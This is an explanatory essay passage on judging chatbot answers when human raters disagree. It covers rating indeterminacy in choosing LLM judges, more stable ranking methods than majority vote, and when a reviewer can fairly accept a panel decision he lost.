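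Sorting whole tasks this way is too coarse for Paula and Frank, because one chatbot answer raises both kinds of question: what the eligibility rules say and whether an omission matters. The agency can keep both reviewers' verdicts on file and still publish a single decision. If it saves only the decision, it can't recover the verdicts later.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Even a record of everyone's verdicts may not show that one person thought either verdict would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the way teams choose AI judges. A team usually asks people for one rating per item, combines the ratings into one label, and picks the judge that matches the labels most often.

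Suppose people think the right verdict is clear for 60 of 100 answers and that either verdict would be reasonable for the other 40. When a form allows only one verdict per answer, they pass all 40. Judge A sees every answer as they do, but fails the 40 when it has to choose. Judge B sees no ambiguity, passes the 40, and gets 10 of the clear answers wrong.

| | Matches when everyone gives one verdict | Matches when everyone gives all reasonable verdicts |
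|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 100 |
| Judge B | 90 | 50 |

The usual method picks Judge B. If the agency wants to flag every answer that a reasonable person might fail, Judge B will miss those 40.

Guerdan and colleagues ran tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual methods picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than the ones the researchers picked by considering all reasonable ratings. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people who chose one rating would also have accepted another. The gap was larger when they assumed this happened more often.

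Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do with ambiguous items, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every rating they find reasonable. This takes more effort, but collecting both these ratings and forced choices for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting both for every item. If a team has only forced choices, it should compare the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's, not just the most common label.

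The agency could put the same question to Paula and Frank. Frank can accept Paula's verdict without giving up his standard if he marks both "pass" and "fail" as reasonable, but not if he marks only "fail".

### Rankings that depend on the raters

When a team compares several chatbots, the ranking can depend on who rated them. If a single vote decides whether an answer passes, changing a rater can reverse the result, and a few reversals can put a different chatbot first. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) measures this by ranking the chatbots with all the raters, then with a random subset, and comparing the two rankings.

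Their alternative to majority vote estimates how each rater tends to label good and bad answers. It then gives each answer partial credit according to how likely it is to be good. Suppose half of all answers are good. Paula passes 95% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, while Frank passes 70% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If Paula passes an answer and Frank fails it, the chance that it is good is

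(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.39

so the answer earns 0.39 of a point instead of 0 or 1. Bonagiri and colleagues found that this made rankings more stable than majority vote did, both in simulations and with real ratings.

However, the calculation assumes that every answer has a correct level of quality, which raters judge more or less accurately. It treats Paula as someone who often mistakes bad answers for good ones, when she may just not require a deadline. If most raters judged as she does, it would probably treat Frank as too strict instead. The ranking could be very stable in both cases, but it would reflect whichever standard most raters shared.

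### Accepting a decision you lost

Whichever method the agency uses, it may publish an answer that Frank still thinks is bad, but he can have good reason to go along with the decision. He and Paula may agree that somebody has to decide, and that a portal with two policies on deadlines would confuse everyone. If they also agree on a fair way to decide, the agency can act without a shared standard. Similarly, Gordon and colleagues call jury learning a form of procedural justice because they defend the way it reaches decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

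Frank has more reason to accept the result if:

- he agreed to the procedure before he knew whom it would favour
- the people who decided heard his argument and could have acted on it
- he would have expected Paula to accept the result if he had won
- the agency will reopen the question if new facts come up, such as a rise in late applications

A procedure can meet all these conditions once and still become unfair over time. If two of the three reviewers always judge as Paula does, Frank will lose every vote about omissions even though each vote counts equally, and he will know this before each meeting.

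Votes also don't measure how much people care. Suppose Frank badly wants answers to include deadlines, Paula badly wants a limit on length, and each is mildly against the other's rule. If a third reviewer opposes both rules, each loses two to one. Frank and Paula would each rather have both rules than neither, so they could agree to support each other's and win both votes, though they would still disagree about what makes an answer good.

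A procedure that is fair to the reviewers may still be unfair to the applicants, who never agreed to it. That is a good reason to give applicants seats on the panel. Frank also shouldn't accept every result, however fair the procedure was. If a medical chatbot left out a warning about a deadly combination of drugs, he would be right to take the matter to someone more senior. Leaving out a benefit deadline can cost people money they need, but the agency can correct the policy if it turns out badly. In that case, Frank can record his objection, apply the rule to the next answer, and raise the matter again when the figures on late applications come in.
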